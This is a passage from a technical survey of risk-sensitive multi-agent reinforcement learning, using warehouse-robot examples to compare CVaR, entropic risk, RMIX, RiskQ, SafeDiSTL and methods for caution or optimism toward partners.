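Under policy B, adding a second independent pair does not lower the CVaR per pair at this α, because fewer than a tenth of shifts contain any jam and the worst tenth still includes them all. With 100 independent pairs, about five jam in a typical shift and an average of about nine jam in the worst tenth of shifts, so the CVaR per pair is about 18. Policy A, the slow squeeze that always costs 12, still has the lower CVaR. B's CVaR per pair falls below A's at roughly 1,500 pairs, the same number as for repeated shifts.

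Real fleets are likely to fall between the last two columns. Suppose a fault in the shared traffic software jams every pair in 1% of shifts, and the pairs otherwise jam independently, just often enough to keep each pair's jam rate at 5%. Tests of a single pair would give the same results as before, and the fleet's mean would still be 10 per pair. But the CVaR per pair would stay above about 27, however many pairs the operator bought. A shared fault in just one shift in 850 is enough to keep A ahead of B for any size of fleet. Pairs that run copies of the same trained policy probably also share some weaknesses, so a designer with a tail budget needs records of what all the pairs did in the same shifts.

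### Who bears the loss

Economists have argued that governments should be risk-neutral because losses are shared among many people. Individuals generally don't value uncertain assets at their expected value, so private investors don't simply choose the investments with the highest expected value. Arrow and Lind (1970) conclude in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* that a government can choose by expected value alone if the public bears the risk, because each taxpayer's share is tiny and the total cost of bearing the risk becomes insignificant.

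The robots can show why this works. Suppose n owners split the bill for one pair equally, and each judges their own share by entropic risk with β = 0.02. For small shares, the extra cost that an owner attaches to the risk is about β/2 times the variance of that owner's share. Splitting the bill n ways divides the variance of each share by n². There are n owners, so the extra cost for all of them together is

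n × (β/2) × σ²/n² = (β/2) × σ²/n,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A single owner would accept a steady cost of up to 65 to avoid B. Ten owners together would accept about 12.1, and 100 owners about 10.2. With eleven or more owners, B is preferable to A's steady 12.

Buying more pairs doesn't have the same effect. A single operator's total bill varies more as the fleet grows, just as it does over more shifts, so Samuelson's objection to careless appeals to the law of large numbers applies here too.

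| Arrangement under B | Steady cost per pair that the owners would accept instead |
|---|---|
| One owner, one pair | 65 |
| One owner, 100 independent pairs | 65 |
| 100 owners share one pair | 10.2 |
| 100 owners share 100 independent pairs | 10.2 |
| 100 owners share 100 pairs that all jam together | 65 |

Samuelson and Vickrey both supported the view that public investment as a whole is practically free of risk, because governments hold large and diversified portfolios. This is compatible with Samuelson's objection, since a government's projects resemble the fourth row of the table, with both a large portfolio and a large number of taxpayers. The last row shows how much the risk depends on whether the projects fail together.

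Arrow and Lind's result also requires the project's returns to be independent of people's other income. Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, examine how taxes can break this condition. Arrow and Lind avoid the problem by assuming that the government taxes away all benefits and compensates all losses, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In an example from Foldes and Rees, an irrigation project raises farmers' incomes and so the tax they pay. This extra tax is a second way the project affects public finances, and it can link the project's returns to everyone's disposable income. The warehouse would have a similar problem if its owners were also its customers, because a jam would delay their orders and add to their repair bill on the same day.

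The pooling argument also holds only for losses that people can share. A hundred owners can share a repair bill, but if a robot breaks a worker's leg, insurance spreads only the medical costs. A designer who uses the mean because losses are pooled should check that the cost signal measures a loss the operator can pool.

### RMIX and each agent's own tail

Each robot has to choose its own actions, even if the operator cares about the tail of the whole team's losses. In a *value factorisation* method, each agent scores its own actions, and during training a mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into a team score. After training, each agent takes the action it scores highest. This works if those actions together form the joint action with the highest team score. QMIX, a widely used method based on expected values, ensures this by requiring that a higher score for one agent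 never lowers the team's score.

*RMIX* replaces each agent's expected value with a CVaR. Each agent predicts a distribution of returns for every action and chooses the action with the highest CVaR. A mixing network like QMIX's then combines the agents' CVaRs. *RMIX* warns that the combined number is not the CVaR of the team's return. The operator can't use it to determine whether the agents' bad outcomes coincide. In the fleet of 100 pairs, this accounted for the difference between 18 and 100.

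The agents share one reward, which doesn't show how much each of them contributed. Training therefore uses each agent's CVaR in place of an individual reward when updating that agent's predicted return distribution. A second network, the risk-level predictor, picks a new α for each agent at every step by comparing the agent's current predicted returns with those from its history. In one recorded StarCraft battle, an agent under heavy attack had α = 0.3. Later, when its team was about to win, the agent had α = 1 and walked away from the fighting.

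The designers compared this predictor with fixed values of α and with QMIX on two StarCraft maps, using five training runs per method.

| Method | Win rate in an even battle | Win rate with five units against six |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 88.3% | 64.8% |
| RMIX, α = 0.1 | 93.5% | 60.7% |
| RMIX, α = 0.5 | 95.2% | 70.8% |
| RMIX, α = 1 | 89.7% | 77.6% |
| RMIX, α chosen by the predictor | 97.1% | 80.0% |

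The full method won most often on both maps, but the table gives only weak support for risk aversion. On the harder map, the win rate rose with every increase in the fixed α, and the most cautious setting did worse than QMIX. The risk-neutral setting (α = 1) beat QMIX by about 13 percentage points there, so something other than risk aversion, perhaps learning whole distributions, must account for much of the improvement. On the easier map, moderate caution did better than α = 1, but the results at α = 1 varied by about 8 points between runs.

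Caution may also improve play by reducing an estimation error, which has little to do with avoiding losses. Learners that always pick the highest estimated value tend to overestimate how good their actions are, and *RMIX* includes a proof that a lower α reduces this bias.

The clearest case for risk aversion came from a grid world in which two agents walked to a goal past dangerous squares. Stepping on a dangerous square ended the episode with a penalty of 100. RMIX learned faster there than the expected-value methods. When RMIX's designers halved the penalty on the smaller map, it ended up doing about as well as the best of those methods, and its results varied more. All of these tests included harm in the reward, with no separate cost or budget, and the designers acknowledge that RMIX doesn't guarantee any exact safety bound.

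### When individual choices disagree with the team's

In the fleet of robots, policy A has the lower CVaR for each pair, at 12 against 100 for B. Across 2,000 independent pairs, B has the lower CVaR for the fleet, at about 11.7 per pair against 12 for A. If every pair minimises its own CVaR, they all choose A, and the fleet's CVaR is higher than it would be under B.

*RiskQ* states the condition that rules out such disagreements. For a risk measure ψ, a team return Z that depends on the joint action, and a return distribution Zᵢ for each agent, it requires

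best joint action under ψ(Z) = (agent 1's best action under ψ(Z₁), …, agent N's best action under ψ(Z_N)).

The condition can fail even when the team's return is just the sum of two agents' returns. In an example from *RiskQ*, each agent chooses between a modest action, which returns 0.25 or 1 with equal probability, and a bold action, which returns 0 or 100 with equal probability. The agents judge each action by its median return, taken here as the lower of the two equally likely values. This is 0.25 for the modest action and 0 for the bold one, so each agent chooses the modest action.

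| Joint action | Median team return, independent outcomes | Median team return, outcomes that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Both modest | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| One modest, one bold | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both bold | 100 | 0 |

If the outcomes are independent, the agents' choices give the team a median of 1.25. Two bold agents would give it a median of 100, because there is a 75% chance that at least one of them gets 100, but neither agent's own median reflects this. If both agents are always lucky or unlucky together, the modest action is also best for the team, so the individual and team objectives agree.

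Choosing actions by their mean return never causes this disagreement when the team's return is the sum of the agents' returns, but it can when a mixing network combines them nonlinearly. In another of *RiskQ*'s examples, the team's return is the sum of the cubes of the agents' returns. Each agent prefers a certain 2 to an even chance of 3 or 0, which averages 1.5. But 2 cubed is 8, while the cube of the gamble's return averages 13.5, so the team does better on average if both agents gamble. RMIX satisfies the condition only at α = 1, because it looks for the joint action with the highest mixed score, and that score is not the team's CVaR.

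RiskQ meets the condition by building the team's distribution one quantile at a time. The team's quantile at each level ω is a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles at the same level:

team quantile(ω) = k₁ × quantile₁(ω) + … + k_N × quantile_N(ω), with no negative weights.

The team's worst tenth then consists of every agent's worst tenth, so the team's CVaR is the same weighted sum of the agents' CVaRs. An agent that raises its own CVaR can only raise the team's. The same is true for a single quantile and for any fixed weighted average of quantiles. WCMASAC, the multi-agent method with a distributional cost critic, also uses this condition.

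Real quantiles add up this way only when the agents' outcomes move together. RiskQ can still learn something useful when they don't, because training compares only the combined distribution with the team's returns. The individual distributions can take any shape that makes the total fit, so an operator shouldn't read them as forecasts of the return each agent would get alone. The formula also can't represent every possible team return. The designers tried three more flexible versions, but these performed worse in their tests.

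RiskQ, published in 2023, did well against the expected-value learners and risk-sensitive methods of its day. It reached the best possible return in the grid world with dangerous squares and was first or close to first on most of the StarCraft maps. Its default setting was risk-averse. A version that chose actions by their mean return did decently on those maps, but not as well. The designers suggest that caution helps in StarCraft because a team needs its units to survive to win.

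The RiskQ paper also introduces a driving game in which one car follows another to a goal and may crash if it exceeds a speed threshold. When speeding always caused a crash, a version of RiskQ with CVaR at α = 0.2 had the highest return and the fewest crashes. When speeding only sometimes caused a crash, a risk-neutral version also had a higher return and fewer crashes than the other methods, so RiskQ's advantage in that game can't have come from risk aversion.

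In another test, about half of the agents used a different risk measure from the rest. The team did worse in most settings, whether that half was risk-seeking, risk-neutral or more strongly risk-averse, with the exception of a simple battle with few agents. Making only some agents more cautious may therefore lead a team to coordinate badly.

### Splitting a shared cost

SafeDiSTL (Zheng et al., October 2026) divides responsibility for a shared cost among the agents but still sets the limit on that cost's mean. The method is meant for cases like the earlier example of three robots carrying a payload.

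The designer writes the constraint in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "the payload never touches an obstacle". This gives a margin at each moment, which is negative when the payload overlaps an obstacle. The cost of an episode is its deepest overlap. The algorithm divides this cost among the steps by assigning each step only the amount by which its overlap exceeds the worst so far. If the overlaps at four successive steps are 0, 2, 1 and 5 centimetres, the step costs are 0, 2, 0 and 3, which add up to the episode's cost of 5.

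The algorithm then works backwards through a simulation of the whole episode to calculate how strongly each robot's action at each step affected the overlap. Suppose these sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1 at the step with a charge of 3, so the robots' shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The algorithm multiplies each share by the charge and by the number of robots, which gives costs of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9. These average to the team's original charge of 3. Each robot's policy update uses its own assigned cost, while the shared Lagrange multiplier still responds to the team's mean episode cost.

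Because means add up, the designer can divide the cost in any proportions without changing the expected team cost. A tail cost can be divided too, but only if the team's total cost determines which episodes are in the tail. For example, the two independent pairs have a joint CVaR of 210 at α = 0.05. Each pair's average cost over the team's worst 5% of shifts is 105, and the two shares add up to 210. If each pair's cost is instead averaged over its own worst 5% of shifts, the result is 200 per pair, which adds up to 400. A tail version of SafeDiSTL would therefore have to identify the team's worst episodes before assigning responsibility within them.

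Zheng and colleagues compared their method with MAPPO-Lagrangian, MACPO and unconstrained MAPPO, training each method six times. In the payload task, an episode was a safe success if the robots reached the goal without touching an obstacle.

| Obstacles | SafeDiSTL | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | Unconstrained MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 7.0% | 0% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
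| 3 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0% | 1.0% |

With one obstacle, unconstrained MAPPO reached the goal in 76% of episodes but usually hit the obstacle on the way. SafeDiSTL reached the goal in 42%. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian was small compared with the variation between runs. In a traffic task, six regions controlled how many vehicles entered a shared centre. The three constrained methods, SafeDiSTL, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, reduced overcrowding to about the same level. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

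The division of responsibility may not explain the whole difference in these comparisons, because SafeDiSTL's cost counts only the deepest violation, while the baselines have a cost at every step. Counting only the deepest violation is also better suited to a payload that one hard knock would break than to wear that builds up over a shift.

The calculation needs a simulator that can compute how each action changes the outcome, and these effects are difficult to compute when objects collide often. Without such a simulator, the designer can estimate them by rerunning the simulation with slightly different actions, which takes more computation. The sensitivities also don't account for direction, so a robot that pushed hard to steer the payload away from an obstacle can get as large a share of the cost as one that pushed it towards the obstacle.

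### Agents with different attitudes to risk

Robots from different companies may share a corridor but have different rewards and attitudes to risk. In *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fei and Xu (2024) study agents that each apply entropic risk to their own reward, with their own β. Because the measure applies to reward, a positive β here makes an agent risk-seeking.

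Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, the reward that agents lose during training because they haven't yet found their best policies. In a game, an agent's gap is how much it could gain by switching to its best policy while the others keep theirs. A simple measure of regret is the largest gap among the agents in each episode, summed over all K episodes.

Agents with a larger β, positive or negative, are harder to train because their objective gives exponentially more weight to rare outcomes. For episodes of H steps, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee grows with the factor

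Φ(β) = (exp(|β|·H) − 1) / (|β|·H).

With ten steps, Φ is about 1.7 for an agent with β = −0.1 and about 2,200 for one with β = −1. The simple measure uses only the largest factor in the group, so an algorithm can look nearly optimal even when every agent has a gap that is acceptable only for the most risk-sensitive agent. Fei and Xu call this *equilibrium bias*.

In their example, the agents don't affect one another at all. At each step, an agent can take a good action with a reward of Φ(β*)/√K, where β* belongs to the most risk-sensitive agent, or a bad action with no reward. An algorithm that always gives the good action to the most sensitive agent and the bad action to everyone else has a total regret of

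K episodes × H steps × Φ(β*)/√K = Φ(β*) × H × √K.

Apart from minor factors, this matches the best possible guarantee under the simple measure, even though only one agent has learned anything. If the most sensitive agent has β = −1 and the others have β = −0.1, training each agent separately would reduce the others' guaranteed regret by a factor of about 1,280.

Their remedy, *risk-balanced regret*, divides each agent's gap by that agent's own factor before taking the largest:

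risk-balanced regret = sum over episodes of the largest value of gapₘ / Φ(βₘ).

Under the new measure, an algorithm that neglects the agents with β = −0.1 has a regret about 1,280 times higher than it should be, so it no longer looks optimal. Fei and Xu also give a learning algorithm with nearly the best possible guarantee under this measure. It can find Nash equilibria and equilibria in which the agents coordinate through a shared random signal. The guarantee applies to small games with finitely many states, and to training in which one central algorithm receives every agent's experience.

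The new measure allows larger gaps for the most risk-sensitive agents. Under its definition of an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.001, the agent with β = −0.1 can be at most 0.0017 points short of its best result, while the agent with β = −1 can be 2.2 points short in a game where the maximum is 10. The larger allowance reflects how much harder that agent's objective is to learn, but it could be a problem if the designer made one robot especially risk-averse to prevent accidents. The designer would then need to check that robot's gap separately, because the risk-balanced regret could be low even if the gap were large.

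## Risk attitudes towards the behaviour of other agents

An agent can be cautious about its environment, about other agents, or about both. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, distinguish *environment risk*, which comes from the random next state, from *policy risk*, which comes from the other agents' choice of actions. Like Son and colleagues, they use a separate risk measure for each, because the other agents' behaviour changes during training while the environment's transition probabilities stay fixed.

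Researchers disagree about whether agents should be optimistic or cautious about their partners. Their experiments measure harm as lost reward, with no separate cost or budget, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety. The risk measures in this section also apply to reward, so a positive β is risk-seeking, as in Fei and Xu's work.

### A coordination game with a noisy partner

Suppose robots A and B can each either help lift a heavy pallet, which takes two robots, or carry small boxes alone. The table shows A's reward, and B's is the same with the roles swapped.

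| | B lifts | B carries boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A lifts | 5 | −5 |
| A carries boxes | 2 | 2 |

This is a version of the *Stag Hunt*, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The payoffs are from *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026). The game has two equilibria in which each robot sticks to one action: both lift and earn 5 each, or both carry boxes and earn 2 each.

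If B lifts with probability q, lifting earns A an average of 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5, while carrying boxes earns 2. A risk-neutral robot therefore lifts only if its partner lifts more than 70% of the time. At the start of training, both robots choose at random, so lifting earns 0 on average, less than carrying boxes, and each robot learns to lift less. Once A lifts only 40% of the time, lifting earns B an average of −1, so B has even more reason to stop, and both robots end up carrying boxes.

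This is *relative overgeneralisation*, in which agents settle on a worse joint action because the better one is costly when a partner errs. Both robots evaluate lifting correctly, since it is a bad choice with a partner that lifts half the time.

If A values lifting by entropic risk instead of the mean, the 70% threshold moves.

| Attitude to the partner | Value of lifting if B lifts half the time | How often B must lift before A does |
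|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, β = −0.2 | −2.17 | 87% |
| Risk-neutral | 0 | 70% |
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.2 | 2.17 | 48% |
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.5 | 3.63 | 22% |

Boxes are worth 2 in every row, so both risk-seeking robots start lifting straight away.

Changing the reward can have the same effect. If the designer trains each robot on the sum of both rewards, the threshold for a risk-neutral robot falls to 35%, because a robot that leaves its partner alone with the pallet now shares the loss. In games with higher penalties for a mismatch, a shared reward may not be enough.

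### The case for optimism

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of optimism for teams with identical rewards. Earlier methods had used optimism as a rule of thumb. Hysteretic Q-learning, for example, learns faster from good surprises than from bad ones, on the grounds that a bad result may be the partner's mistake. Zhang and colleagues replace such rules with an *optimistic value function*:

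V(s) = (1/β) ln E[exp(β·Q(s, a))], averaged over the joint actions a that the policies choose,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)], averaged over the next states s′.

The first line applies entropic risk to the agents' actions. The second takes an ordinary mean over what the environment does next.

The first line is also the solution to a problem in which the agent imagines a better joint policy π̂ but pays for departing from the real one, π:

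V(s) = max over π̂ of [ mean of Q under π̂ − (1/β) × KL divergence of π̂ from π ].

In the pallet game with β = 0.2, suppose A has decided to lift and B lifts half the time. A then values lifting as if B lifted 88% of the time, which would earn 3.81 on average. Subtracting the penalty of 1.64 for this optimism gives the 2.17 in the table.

Because the second line takes an ordinary mean, A is not optimistic about the floor. Suppose A could instead drive up a ramp alone, earning 5 if the ramp is dry and −5 if it is wet, each half the time. These rewards have the same distribution as those from lifting with B. Under a risk-seeking measure of total reward, both options would have a value of 2.17, and A would choose the ramp even though boxes earn more on average. Under the optimistic value function, the ramp's value is its mean, 0.

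During training, each joint action gets a weight of exp(β × advantage). With β = 0.2, an action worth 5 more than average has a weight of 2.7 and one worth 5 less has a weight of 0.37, so the better action counts about seven times as much. As β approaches zero, the method becomes an ordinary policy gradient.

In the version that learns from samples, each agent needs only its own actions, the state and the reward, but the environment is assumed to be deterministic. The method averages exponentials of the observed rewards, so if the next state were random, the average would reflect that randomness as well as the partner's choices. In a warehouse where wet floors make movement unpredictable, the method would therefore no longer separate the two sources of risk as the theory does.

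Optimism makes the robots more likely to reach the better equilibrium, but it doesn't remove the bad one, in which both carry boxes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for policies that always take the same action in a given state, the points where their method can stop are exactly the Nash equilibria. The inflated values disappear once the policies stop being random.

The first experiment uses a grid in which two agents each move around a ring of four positions. Both get the highest reward if they stay at position 2, but if one of them strays to position 1 or 3, they incur a penalty of 10. Staying at position 4 is a safer equilibrium with a lower reward. With exactly calculated values, the risk-neutral method spent most of its time at position 4, and the optimistic method spent most of its time at position 2. The grid was built to show relative overgeneralisation, so the result confirms the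 mechanism but doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

The second experiment is a standard task in which two agents tilt a table to keep a ball in the centre. The results are the mean and standard deviation over ten random seeds.

| Method | Final return |
|---|---|
| Optimistic, β = 0.04 | 169.2 ± 1.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.01 | 168.6 ± 2.0 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.003 | 168.1 ± 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 ± 2.0 |
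| Decentralised Q-learning | 167.1 ± 4.1 |

The best setting, β = 0.04, beat ordinary decentralised Q-learning by 2.1 points, or about 1.3%. With ten seeds, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The gap to hysteretic Q-learning is even smaller, and both comparisons use the best of three settings. The steady trend across settings is more convincing, since returns rose and became less variable with each increase in β.

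The return measures how well the agents balanced the ball and includes no safety cost. Optimism could raise such a cost during training. In the pallet game, a robot that starts lifting while its partner lifts half the time will fail in half of its attempts.

### Equilibria that cautious agents can compute

One mathematical argument for caution about other agents starts from the problems with Nash equilibria, which are hard to compute and of which a game may have several. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) replaces them with *risk-averse quantal response equilibria*. In these, each player is risk-averse about the others' actions and *boundedly rational*, meaning it favours better actions but gives every action some probability.

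In a two-player game, player i chooses its policy πᵢ to maximise

min over p of [ mean reward if the partner plays p + (1/τ) × KL divergence of p from the partner's policy ] + ε × bonus for randomness.

The player acts as if an adversary could replace its partner but incurred a penalty for every departure from the partner's real behaviour. A larger τ lowers this penalty and makes the player more cautious; τ corresponds to −β in the pallet table. In any game, algorithms can provably find equilibria between such players in polynomial time if the players are cautious enough and their choices are random enough.

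Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, extended the idea to games with no fixed end and gave a Q-learning algorithm that provably converges. A year later, the same pair weakened the conditions and proved convergence for an actor-critic method, which is closer to what practitioners use (Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*). For two players and one common choice of penalty and bonus, a one-shot game has a unique equilibrium if

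16 × ε₁ × ε₂ × τ₁ × τ₂ > 1.

This condition doesn't involve the rewards, so a designer can guarantee a unique equilibrium by choosing the agents' parameters, without knowing anything about the game. For Markov games, the proof also requires a sufficiently small discount factor, and the actor has to learn faster than the critic, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The algorithm requires access to the other agent's policy.

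The condition works by making the players respond less to each other. There is little left to coordinate when τ becomes very large, because a player then prepares for the worst and ignores what its partner actually does, or when ε is very large, because it then acts almost at random.

In the pallet game with ε = 0.2 and the same type of bonus, risk-neutral robots have two stable equilibria. In one, each robot lifts about 92% of the time, and in the other, about 3%. The condition for uniqueness is τ > 1.25. At that level of caution, only the second equilibrium remains, so the robots are certain to converge, but to the worse outcome.

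Zhang and Mazumdar found in their experiments that risk aversion made training steadier. In a grid game, risk-averse training converged faster and more consistently than risk-neutral training over ten runs. Cooperating in this game gives a medium reward at every step, while defecting gives a high reward if the other agent cooperates and nothing if both defect. They also compared final rewards over five runs of Simple Tag, in which two agents chase a third whose policy is fixed.

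| Method | Final reward |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse actor-critic | 36.7 ± 2.7 |
| MAPPO | 35.5 ± 4.9 |
| MADDPG, an older actor-critic method for teams | 30.2 ± 9.5 |

The lead over MAPPO is about half a standard error. The smaller spread between runs is consistent with the theory, although Zhang and Mazumdar acknowledge that some of their settings don't satisfy the theory's condition. Mild risk aversion may therefore make training more stable even where it doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium.

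Gonzales and colleagues study games with too many states to list. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. Their algorithm estimates each agent's values, adds a bonus for situations with little data, and solves for a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium at each step.

This equilibrium changes smoothly when the estimates change, whereas a Nash equilibrium can change abruptly. Suppose two robots earn 1 if they meet at dock 1, α if they meet at dock 2, and nothing otherwise. An algorithm that picks the better equilibrium sends them to dock 1 if it estimates α as 0.99 and to dock 2 if it estimates 1.01. Small estimation errors can therefore make the agents switch plans from one episode to the next.

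Their bound on the total regret over K episodes has one term that grows with √K and another that grows with K. The second term vanishes only if the algorithm estimates the risks and solves for the equilibria exactly. With any fixed error, the bound on the average regret per episode shrinks only to a positive constant.

### Playing with unfamiliar partners

The other argument for caution is that agents often have to work with partners they didn't train with. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame many failures with new partners on *free-riding*, in which one agent learns during training to leave the work to the other, so that nothing gets done if two free-riders are later paired.

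In some games, agents share a reward but each incurs a penalty for its own effort. For example, two robots push a crate towards a target. Both receive a penalty of half the squared distance by which their combined push misses the target, and each receives a further penalty of half the square of its own push.

Suppose the target needs a combined push of 10 from two robots. Risk-neutral robots each push 3.33, because each has an incentive to leave some of the effort to the other. A risk-averse robot pushes harder in case its partner pushes too little.

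| Each robot's push | Shared penalty | Own effort | Total loss per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 (risk-neutral) | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| 4 (mild caution) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 (strong caution) | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

These figures leave out the losses from random variation in the pushes, which are the same in every row. Mild caution makes both robots better off, but strong caution makes them work too hard. Qu and colleagues prove that for a class of games like this one, the expected shared reward rises with caution throughout the range where the equilibrium exists. They call this a "free lunch", but beyond some point more caution increases the robots' own losses.

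A second theorem shows that in two-player games with finitely many actions, if the players' expected effort costs differ by δ, no such equilibrium exists once τ exceeds a constant divided by δ². For example, suppose two robots, A and B, each get a reward of 1 if at least one of them does a job, and doing it has an effort cost of 0.4. If B does the job 90% of the time, A gets 0.9 on average by free-riding and 0.6 for certain by working. If A is risk-neutral, it free-rides. With τ = 4, A values free-riding at only 0.54, so it prefers to work.

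To train larger systems, Qu and colleagues give each agent its own learned adversary. The agent trains with this adversary in place of its partner, and the adversary learns to lower the agent's reward while staying close to the partner's current policy. They compare this method, SRPO, with IPPO, in which each agent runs ordinary policy optimisation on its own.

In a game based on the video game Overcooked, agents shared the rewards for moving onions to a pot, but each was penalised for its own movements and collisions. IPPO always produced a free-rider, and its agents did badly with partners from other training runs. SRPO's agents shared the work, earned more in training and did as well with new partners as in training. In a separate version of Tag, SRPO's chasers did slightly worse than IPPO's in training, but they kept almost all of their performance with new partners and a new runner,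 while IPPO's performance fell sharply. SRPO's results with new partners were also steadier than IPPO's in a simplified four-player version of the card game Hanabi.

SRPO also helped small language models that solved school maths problems together over three rounds of debate. A problem counted as solved only if both models gave the right answer. Across six pairings of models of different sizes, SRPO raised this joint accuracy by 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points, with the largest gain from 71.1% to 84.8%. When trained models were paired with an untrained model from another family, their own accuracy rose by 1.6 to 8.4 points. Qu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

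Gonzales and colleagues also tested agents in a version of Overcooked. When the partner made a fixed, unhelpful move 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their performance, while risk-neutral agents and agents trained to play Nash equilibria kept less than 40%. The risk-neutral agents were also boundedly rational, which suggests that risk aversion caused the difference.

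In another test, moderately cautious agents earned two to three times as much as their new Nash-trained partners. This compares two members of the same team, so it doesn't show that the team as a whole did better.

### The price of paranoia

The pallet game has none of the features that make caution useful in the crate game, and Ganguly and colleagues argue that caution makes cooperation there harder to maintain. The *price of paranoia* in their title is the best total reward divided by the total when everyone plays safe, which is 10/4 = 2.5 in the pallet game.

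The paper's risk measure is entropic value at risk, which is related to entropic risk and is approximated as the mean reward minus β standard deviations, so a positive β is risk-averse. Carrying boxes always earns 2, so only lifting is penalised for variation. At β = 0.1, the partner has to lift about 74% of the time before lifting is worthwhile, up from 70%. The paper's formula gives 70.5% because it divides the increase by the difference between the best and worst payoffs, which is 10 here. That division appears to be a mistake, but risk aversion raises the threshold with or without it.

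One set of simulations varied the agent's risk attitude and the partner's noise. With 40% noise, risk-averse agents ended up cooperating only about half the time, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90%. The thresholds in the pallet game suggest why. If noise means that a willing partner chooses at random 40% of the time, the partner still lifts in 80% of rounds. That is enough for a risk-neutral robot but not for a risk-averse one with a threshold of 87%.

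These simulations support the claim that caution hurts cooperation, but not the paper's other main claim, that risk-neutral learners stop cooperating when partners are noisy. The risk-neutral agents kept cooperating even at the highest noise level.

Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the rewards alone and reducing how much the agent learns from each attempt to cooperate. Their method, RATTL, multiplies the update after a cooperative action by

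1 / (1 + β·p̂(1 − p̂)),

where p̂ is a running estimate of how often the partner cooperates. At β = 1 and p̂ = 0.7, the factor is 0.83. The agent thus learns least from cooperation when its partner is hardest to predict.

The RATTL paper claims that the method always lowers the threshold for cooperation. Algebraically, however, the effect depends on the agent's recent average reward, which is the baseline for judging each result. Suppose the partner lifts exactly 70% of the time, so lifting and boxes both earn 2 on average. If the robot has recently averaged 4, both actions fall short of the baseline by 2, but RATTL shrinks the shortfall for lifting to 1.65, so the robot shifts towards lifting. If it has recently averaged 1, both actions exceed the baseline, but RATTL shrinks the excess for lifting, so the robot shifts towards boxes. The method can therefore help a successful team keep cooperating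 but make it harder for a struggling team to start.

In a second set of experiments, RATTL with β = 1 cooperated more than 92% of the time with a partner that acted at random. An ordinary learner did so roughly 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the test, and RATTL with β = −1 about 10% of the time. The paper calls β = 1 "risk-seeking" here and "risk-averse" in the first set of simulations. Neither label fits well, because RATTL scales good and bad surprises equally, which is closer to changing the learning rate than the attitude to risk. The partner also didn't learn, so these experiments don't test the situation that the paper sets out to explain.

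### Which results conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the games. A partner's failure can make an agent's own effort less useful or more useful, depending on the game. If a pallet takes two robots to lift, a robot lifting alone achieves nothing, so a cautious robot withdraws. If a robot is pushing a crate with a weak partner, each extra unit of force achieves more, so a cautious robot pushes harder. Economists call the robots' efforts *complements* in the first case and *substitutes* in the second.

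| Game | If the partner does less, own effort is | Effect of caution |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet game (Stag Hunt) | Less useful | Less cooperation |
| Pushing a crate | More useful | More effort, eventually too much |
| Job that needs only one robot | More useful | Less free-riding |

Optimism has the opposite effects. It helps robots start lifting the pallet, but an optimistic robot would push the crate less, because it expects its partner to make up the difference.

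The Stag Hunt experiment by Gonzales and colleagues fits this pattern, although they argue for caution more broadly. Two agents moved around a grid and earned 4 each for hunting the stag together, 2 for the hare, and nothing for hunting the stag alone. The most risk-averse agents settled on the hare, with a team return near 20, while the least risk-averse hunted the stag and reached about 60. In the experiments, a low τ means strong caution, the reverse of the paper's definition. The risk-neutral learners also chose the stag. The threshold in this game is only 50%, so a risk-neutral learner needs less luck than in the pallet game.

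When the partner began to behave erratically, the hare hunters kept a larger share of their original return than the stag hunters did. But the hare hunters' original return was only 20, compared with 60 for the stag hunters. Even if the cautious hare hunters lost nothing, the stag hunters would have had to lose more than two-thirds of their return to end up with less.

The results of the two Tag experiments come closer to a real conflict, because both experiments had two chasers and a runner with a fixed policy. Qu and colleagues found that caution slightly lowered rewards in training, while Zhang and Mazumdar found that cautious agents earned slightly higher rewards than MAPPO agents. But the papers use different algorithms, and Zhang and Mazumdar's difference is well within the variation between runs, so neither result establishes how caution affects performance with a familiar partner.

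Another difference is whether the partner can still learn. Optimism works in the pallet game because B is learning too. Once A lifts every time, lifting earns B 5 instead of 2, so B has a reason to join in. If B has finished training and will always lift half the time, the optimistic A keeps lifting and earns 0 on average, when carrying boxes would have earned it 2. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that trained together, while Qu and colleagues paired agents with strangers whose policies were fixed, so both can be right about the partners they studied.

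## Experiments comparing expected-cost and tail-cost training

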